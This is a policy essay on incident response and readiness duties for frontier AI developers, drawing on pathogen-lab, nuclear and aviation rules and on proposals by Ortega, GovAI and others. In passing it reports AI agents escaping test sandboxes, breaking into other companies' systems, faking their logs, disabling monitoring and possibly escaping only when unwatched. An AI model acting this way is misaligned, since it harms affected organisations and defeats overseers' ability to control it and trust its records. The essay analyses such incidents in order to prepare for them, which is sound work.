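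Each laboratory must write a response plan based on the risks at its site, keep it in the workplace and submit it when registering. The plan must cover theft, loss, release, fires, storms and breaches of computer security. It must set out lines of authority, arrangements with local emergency responders and the location of protective equipment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Incident Response Plan* guidance calls for a floor plan showing the equipment.

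The laboratory must review the plan and hold a drill or exercise at least once a year. It must then record how the exercise tested the plan, what problems came up, what corrective action it took and who took part. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Drills and Exercises Guidance* notes that separate rules also require yearly exercises of the laboratory's security and biosafety plans.

Much of the rule would need only a change of nouns to fit an AI developer:

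| Laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|
| A vial is missing from the inventory | A model is running that is not on the company's list |
| Someone steals a pathogen | Someone steals a model's weights |
| A pathogen escapes, perhaps in an infected animal | An agent reaches outside systems |
| The intruder alarm fails (for the most dangerous pathogens) | An agent disables the monitoring |

The inventory row may be the most useful. OpenAI's overlooked model would have counted as a discrepancy under such an inventory rule, and the company's staff would have needed a procedure for finding it.

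Section 73.14 would be easy to copy because it requires little, but a laboratory could meet its yearly drill requirement with an undemanding exercise. The rule sets no time limits or minimum difficulty and does not require an outside observer. Laboratories can also tell more easily than AI developers what such a rule covers, because the government lists the dangerous pathogens by name, while developers may not know which of their models are dangerous until they test them.

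### Who would come to help

A pathogen laboratory can plan with the local fire brigade and hospital, but AI developers have no obvious equivalent. In 2026, most of the outside help came from other companies or by luck. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own machines, a software registry removed the malicious package, and a spam filter caught the false murder tip.

State laws in the US name offices to receive incident reports, but those offices may have nobody who can trace an agent or shut down a server. According to the House of Lords Library, the UK has no AI-specific legislation and relies on existing rules for each area in which people use AI. National cybersecurity agencies are probably the best candidates for responding to AI incidents. In May, six of them from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). That cooperation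 is a start, but managing an emergency together would require much more.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks. Only around 40 per cent had them for emergency response and learning from incidents, and around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

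These figures probably overstate some governments' readiness and understate others', because a published plan may never have been tried, as with BP's spill plan, and a government may keep its best plans secret. The assessment is more convincing on the general pattern that countries find it easier to watch for trouble than to prepare for it.

### What governments would need in a crisis

In an early scenario study, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government could detect and prepare for AI emergencies, including a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise run four times in 2025, with different groups playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had struck vehicles, robots and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the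 second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but needed its help to lock down networks if AI agents had acted alone, and they could hardly do both. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem in July, when it reported an attack to law enforcement without knowing that OpenAI's test was responsible. The players also thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems and no detailed plan for doing so. They found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

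Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four exercises were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. Their opinions are useful for finding gaps, but they do not measure what agencies can do. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread very widely. A companion exercise by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used a biological threat and produced a different list of needs, including better disease surveillance and early warning. One general plan for "AI emergencies" may therefore be too vague to help.

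Mengesha and colleagues looked for preparations that would be useful across many scenarios, without predicting which scenario was most likely. They collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-aided biological and cyber threats. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model already in use, and rated 13 of them. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

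They judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them at once, and none of the 12 had a substitute, so partial readiness is much less valuable than it sounds. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all would work is 0.9 to the 12th power, or about 28 per cent. Raising each to 95 per cent would give 54 per cent.

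This was a small pilot. The team assigned the ratings itself, rated each capability at most twice, and calls the results illustrative. The finding about coordination is easier to trust, because coordination stayed near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose, and the finding fits what happened at Three Mile Island and Sioux City.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead agency now for each kind of AI crisis and check that their contacts with developers, suppliers and allies work. Both steps cost little and would help staff know whom to call, but neither would give an agency the power to shut down a model.

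## Should readiness be required? The case for and against

Some laws already make frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, so the debate is about how much more to require. A government could require a company to write a response plan, show in a drill that it works, report incidents or fix their causes. Someone can favour one of these duties and oppose the rest. For instance, a company may be willing to run drills but dislike compulsory reporting.

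### Two proposals

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the more demanding scheme. Before releasing a frontier model in the United States, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The company might claim that the model can't help a programmer with no security training attack a power grid, and cite a trial in which such people did no better with the model than without it. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case.

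With this definition, much of the argument would happen before an event, when people are under less pressure. Staff on night duty would compare the event with a list of claims instead of judging whether it "could plausibly" lead to disaster. They would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, perhaps through a phone line staffed day and night. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order changes.

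In Ortega's example, a company has claimed that its safeguards resist attempts to trick the model. It then discovers that someone got past them and used the model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The company tells the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid. After 20 days the agency begins looking for the cause. It finds the trick that beat the company's filter and builds tests from it that every developer must run before releasing a model. Airworthiness directives work similarly, since one airline's accident can lead to repairs on everybody's aircraft.

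Ortega admits that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, because every claim creates something to report. The agency could address this by reviewing each case before release and insisting on broad claims. The scheme also covers only models in public use, so it would miss most of the 2026 incidents. Ortega notes, however, that companies could also write cases for models used internally. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

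In September 2026, Zaheed Kara wrote *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, in response to that breach and similar cases. The table lists the brief's seven recommendations alongside examples from 2026.

| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI's alert of 27 June went to no regulator |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the known incidents happened in tests |
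| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own investigators |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operator | Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | California sued OpenAI after it had published a detailed report |
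| Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share the lessons | Agents got past OpenAI's package server again within two days of its repair |

Neither proposal includes a drill, so a company could comply with both without ever having practised shutting a model down. If readiness means a proven ability, neither proposal would require it. The yearly exercise at pathogen laboratories comes closer, although a laboratory can make the exercise easy.

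### Why supporters want a legal duty

Ortega argues that AI developers should have duties to prepare for incidents and report them, similar to those that US law places on organisations in charge of comparable hazards. In the worst case, a reactor accident, an aircraft used as a weapon or a leak from a pathogen laboratory could kill thousands of people within months, and AI models might soon help someone cause as many deaths. In the older industries, these duties apply well before anyone is in danger. In 2024, for example, a nuclear plant in Connecticut had to report that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

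The argument does not really depend on the prospect of thousands of deaths, since US airports must rehearse for crashes that kill a few hundred people at most. It does require a reason to expect serious harm, and in 2025 Ortega accepted that the models then in use probably posed no such threat. The break-ins of 2026 make the worry more concrete, though they injured nobody. Even if AI is as dangerous as these industries, that doesn't show which duties work. Deepwater drilling was dangerous enough to justify requiring a response plan, but the one BP had did little good.

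Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an economic reason for requiring readiness. A company that prepares well spends more on staff and develops more slowly, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a response team costs $10 million a year and prevents $40 million of expected harm, of which only $4 million would have fallen on the company. Society would gain a net $30 million, but the company would lose $6 million and might also fall behind a rival that spends the money on a faster release.

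Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to together contribute enough to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

Offshore drilling fits this argument well, since any one oil company was unlikely to need a cap and none kept one ready. Philips fits it less well, because its delay over the foam hurt its own business, which shows that managers can also neglect a risk to their own company. A legal duty might help in both cases, but for different reasons.

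Courts offer another way to make companies pay for harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found it negligent because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. An AI company that skipped an inexpensive drill might lose on the same reasoning, even if no law required drills. But courts usually act after the harm, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had compensated everyone. Many victims of the 2026 incidents, by contrast, lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

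Supporters also point out that, according to GovAI, the public learned of those incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into, and the developers themselves. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper approached it. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A duty that applied to all companies would reduce this disadvantage.

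Requiring readiness would do less to reduce delay, because most of the delay over the false murder tip came before Anthropic noticed it. Supporters who want earlier warnings also need to ask for better monitoring.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study of US states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. However, complaints are a rough measure of crime, and a data breach is much easier to define than a loss of control.

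Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined the version NASA runs for railways. AI developers compete fiercely and have no strong unions to help run such a scheme, so they may behave more like the railway companies.

### Planning for something nobody has seen

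Opponents reply that nobody knows what to plan for. A government that demands a plan for an unfamiliar disaster may receive a fantasy document, as the Minerals Management Service did from BP, and then relax because it has a plan.

The best answer is to require AI developers to have certain abilities without specifying the scenarios they must prepare for, as the nuclear rule on portable pumps does. In almost any incident on its own computers, a developer will need to stop every copy of a model, save the records and reach the people affected. This approach fits the break-ins of 2026 very well, but it does not help when someone misuses a downloaded model.

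A rule written too early may also lock in bad practice. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, call this an "evidence dilemma": acting early could entrench policies that do not work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The industry cases support the first concern. The rules on offshore spill plans still date from 1997, even though their formula helped BP overstate how much oil its skimmers could recover in 2010.

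Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency narrow power to update the definitions as people learn more. That may not be enough. BSEE had the power to propose new rules on spill plans, but its update has been stuck for years. An expiry date that forces a review would be safer, at least for technical details.

Even FMF, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges a risk in waiting. It warns that today's norms and institutions will be difficult to revise once a major incident forces people to decide under pressure. Mengesha goes further and argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. That is convincing for drills and contact lists, which are easy to change, but less so for detailed test methods, which companies may spend years building their systems around.

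### Paperwork and cost

Some people worry that compliance will replace real preparation, and FMF's warning about reporting duties is one version of this concern. In a small company, the engineer who has to stop an agent may also have to write the report. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident that found formal compliance had allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

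The cases support this objection, but they also suggest a remedy, which is to require companies to pass a test instead of submitting a document. BP could satisfy the MMS with a document, but a company required to lower a cap onto a test wellhead has to show that it can do so. The objection is therefore much weaker against a required test, though it remains strong against required documents.

Cost figures are scarce, and the best ones are for incident reporting. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in 16 sectors to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimated that its rule would cost companies and the government about $2.6 billion over 11 years, or $236 million a year.

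The process has also been slow. CISA was due to finish the rule in autumn 2025 but delayed it after companies objected that a broad definition would flood the agency with minor reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) described the final rule as still pending in September 2026, four and a half years after the law passed.

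Many of the complaints concern duplication. Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a June town hall at which speakers from several industries said they would face overlapping duties to report the same attack. Congress has heard such complaints increasingly often, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. AI developers could face the same problem. California, New York and the EU have different reporting deadlines, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House task force has put a senior defence official in charge of designing another reporting process. A single form that every authority accepts would remove much of the burden without weakening any duty.

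Preparation would probably cost a frontier developer little relative to its revenue. Employing 20 people to prepare for incidents, many more than Denver's airport assigned to exercises, would cost $10 million a year at $500,000 each. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, and 0.1 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. Drills that interrupt service cost more, since the $10 billion company earns about $1.1 million an hour. But it could rehearse most of its response on internal models, without cutting off customers.

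If a law prevented a company from releasing a model until it had passed a drill, the delay could cost far more than staff. The dispute over Shoreham's emergency plan was so expensive because it came late. A government that wants to make passing a drill a condition of release should hold the drill before an expensive training run, when failing costs less and the regulator is under less pressure to overlook a failure.

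### Deadlines and near misses

FMF objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. A company that hasn't found it then has to guess or file something it will later withdraw. Anthropic, for example, had to correct its first account of its break-ins.

Other industries deal with this by splitting the report in two. Airlines, for example, notify the NTSB at once and file a written report later. A nuclear plant has between one and 24 hours to give the NRC its first notice, depending on severity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* and Arnold and Llerena favour a similar arrangement for serious AI incidents. FMF's objection therefore justifies asking for very little in the first notice, but not delaying it.

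The two sides disagree more sharply about near misses. GovAI wants companies to report them, while FMF thinks voluntary channels are generally better for minor incidents and early warning signs. The likely volume of reports seems to support FMF's view. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. At the upper end of that estimate, an AI industry with ten harmful incidents a year would send its regulator another 3,000 reports, or about 12 every working day. A small office could hardly read them all carefully, let alone investigate them.

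But voluntary sharing can fail, as it did when United's warning never reached TWA before the airline's 1974 crash. A law could require companies to report a few kinds of near miss that anyone can recognise, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or disabling a monitor. Companies could report the rest to a confidential scheme.

FMF is right that definitions have to be precise. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled cars for the fault it had disputed. Precise definitions can still be broad. "Any agent that leaves its sandbox" is clearer than California's deception category and covers far more.

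FMF also fears that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its six members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, and it says this has already led to concrete improvements. A law could protect the exchange by stating that a company does not have to report something merely because it has told a competitor. A company whose agent had escaped would still have to report the escape, whether or not it had told others.

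*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, raises a different danger. If developers must report every escape, they will train their models to stop escaping, which might teach some models to escape only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall whether models stopped escaping or hid their escapes. The post still favours compulsory reporting, partly because today's models misbehave fairly openly and that evidence may not last. Regulators therefore have reason to distrust a falling count unless outside testers have also looked for hidden escapes.

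### Candid reports and lawsuits

A useful incident report explains what failed and what the staff knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may discourage other companies from publishing so much, although the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details.

Kierans and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that thorough records reduce a company's liability by showing that it took care. Both views can be right, because a full record helps a careful company and hurts a careless one. That is fair, but it gives careless companies a reason not to keep full records. Rules on which data to preserve, as GovAI recommends, would make it harder for them to avoid keeping them.

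GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises an earlier version of the idea, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. If the law only stops a court from using the report as evidence, someone whose data an agent stole can still sue and prove the case from the company's logs. Cancelling the company's liability would leave that person without compensation so that the regulator could get information. The narrower protection is much easier to justify, and reports under CIRCIA already have some protection of this kind.

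Aviation also separates learning from punishment, by giving limited protection from penalties to pilots who report to NASA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found that reporting schemes rarely combine the two successfully, which is why many industries use a separate scheme for each. Companies may be more open with investigators who can't fine them.

Such an investigator needs a firm legal basis. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board modelled on the NTSB, but it did so by executive order and didn't give the board the power to demand documents. The board produced a well-regarded inquiry into a breach at Microsoft, but the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was still investigating an attack on telephone companies. The NTSB has lasted since the 1960s because Congress wrote it into law, so the independent investigations GovAI proposes would probably need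 a statute too.

### The power to order a shutdown

Officials could abuse the power to shut down models, for instance to punish a company that had criticised them. They could also cut off people who rely on a model, as happened to Anthropic's customers under the export controls of June 2026.

The pending FRONTIER Act would guard against abuse by limiting who can act and for how long. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company would get a fast hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

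These limits would do little for a hospital that lost its AI system for 45 days. It would need to have arranged a fallback, such as an older model, before the shutdown order. This objection therefore remains strong for models in public use, but it is weak for internal tests, where a mistaken shutdown mostly wastes computing time.

Lawmakers also don't need to settle the dispute over government powers before imposing a simpler duty. They could require developers to be able to stop their own models, and to prove it, without letting officials decide when developers must do so.

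### Developers whom the rules miss

A law on frontier developers has little effect on someone who downloads an open-weight model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this the more urgent problem. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The models ran on local machines, so no developer could have switched the worm off. Strict duties might also push some customers towards foreign models with fewer conditions.

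Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting should extend to open models and widely used agents, but they do not argue for dropping it for frontier models. Ortega leaves open-weight models for later research but suggests that whoever hosts one might report incidents. This would work for a large cloud company but hardly at all for a criminal running a model on a few machines at home.

The gap between countries may also be narrower than opponents suggest. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China require its frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, and they see Chinese, European and American policy converging on them. Mengesha thinks worldwide agreement is unrealistic for now and proposes starting with national or two-country arrangements that can be linked later.

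Rules that require readiness will miss some developers, which limits what they can achieve. That is not reason enough to reject them, because most of the agents that reached other organisations' computers in 2026 came from a few large companies that American and European law can cover.

### Middle courses

Duties can grow with the size of the developer or the danger of the model. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published framework and an annual audit. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

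Money and computing power are easy to measure, but a small company might train a dangerous model with little of either. Ortega's scheme tracks danger more closely, since a harmless model produces few reportable events, but it relies more on companies judging their own models correctly. A sensible law might use computing power to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those companies must do.

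Regulators could also observe drills without prescribing how a company responds. In a hypothetical drill, an inspector arrives unannounced and asks a company to stop every copy of one internal model and hand over the logs. The company's inventory lists 40 copies. Staff stop 38 within ten minutes and another after two hours. They find the last one the next day, along with a forty-first that nobody had listed. The inspector records the times, and the company has three months to explain the unlisted copy and repeat the drill.

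The rule requiring this drill would not specify how to build a shutdown switch, so it would not go out of date when someone builds a better one. That answers the worry about early rules and most of the worry about paperwork. Companies would still prepare for the drill they expected, so inspectors would have to vary it. Inspectors would also need money and technical skill, and BSEE's missed targets for unannounced exercises show that a government can easily neglect both.

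Mengesha proposes a registry for emergencies that involve several organisations. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, utilities and government agencies would each file what they would do and what would trigger it. The authority could then spot conflicts between plans, such as a developer expecting its cloud provider to cut off an agent while the provider waits for the developer's instructions. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

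Mengesha admits that companies could file responses they cannot or will not carry out, that everyone might mistake filing for preparation, and that industry or officials might influence which scenarios the registry includes. Regular exercises would expose some of the empty promises.

### Where the two sides really differ

Much of the disagreement goes away when people specify which duty they mean. FMF and GovAI both want useful reports. FMF also says that tested procedures and named teams improve the response, and neither group has a reason to object to a company rehearsing its own shutdown.

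Supporters and opponents of broad readiness duties disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake while evidence is limited. Opponents fear that companies will spend money and time preparing for harm that never comes, while supporters fear that outsiders will suffer harm that a company could have prevented. Regulators split similarly over grounding the 737 MAX in March 2019. More incident data would narrow the disagreement, but people who agreed on every probability could still differ over how much delay a given risk justifies.

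The other disagreement is over who decides. FMF wants the companies that will have to report to help define what is reportable, and prefers that most near misses be shared voluntarily. GovAI wants independent investigators and someone to check the repairs, and Ortega would let an agency impose changes on the whole industry. The choice depends partly on whether one trusts developers or governments more, and the cases give reasons to doubt both. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after agents had scanned its network, and the MMS approved a plan for the Gulf of Mexico that included protecting walruses, which do not live there. An observed drill requires less trust in either, because the company and the inspector can both see whether the model has stopped.
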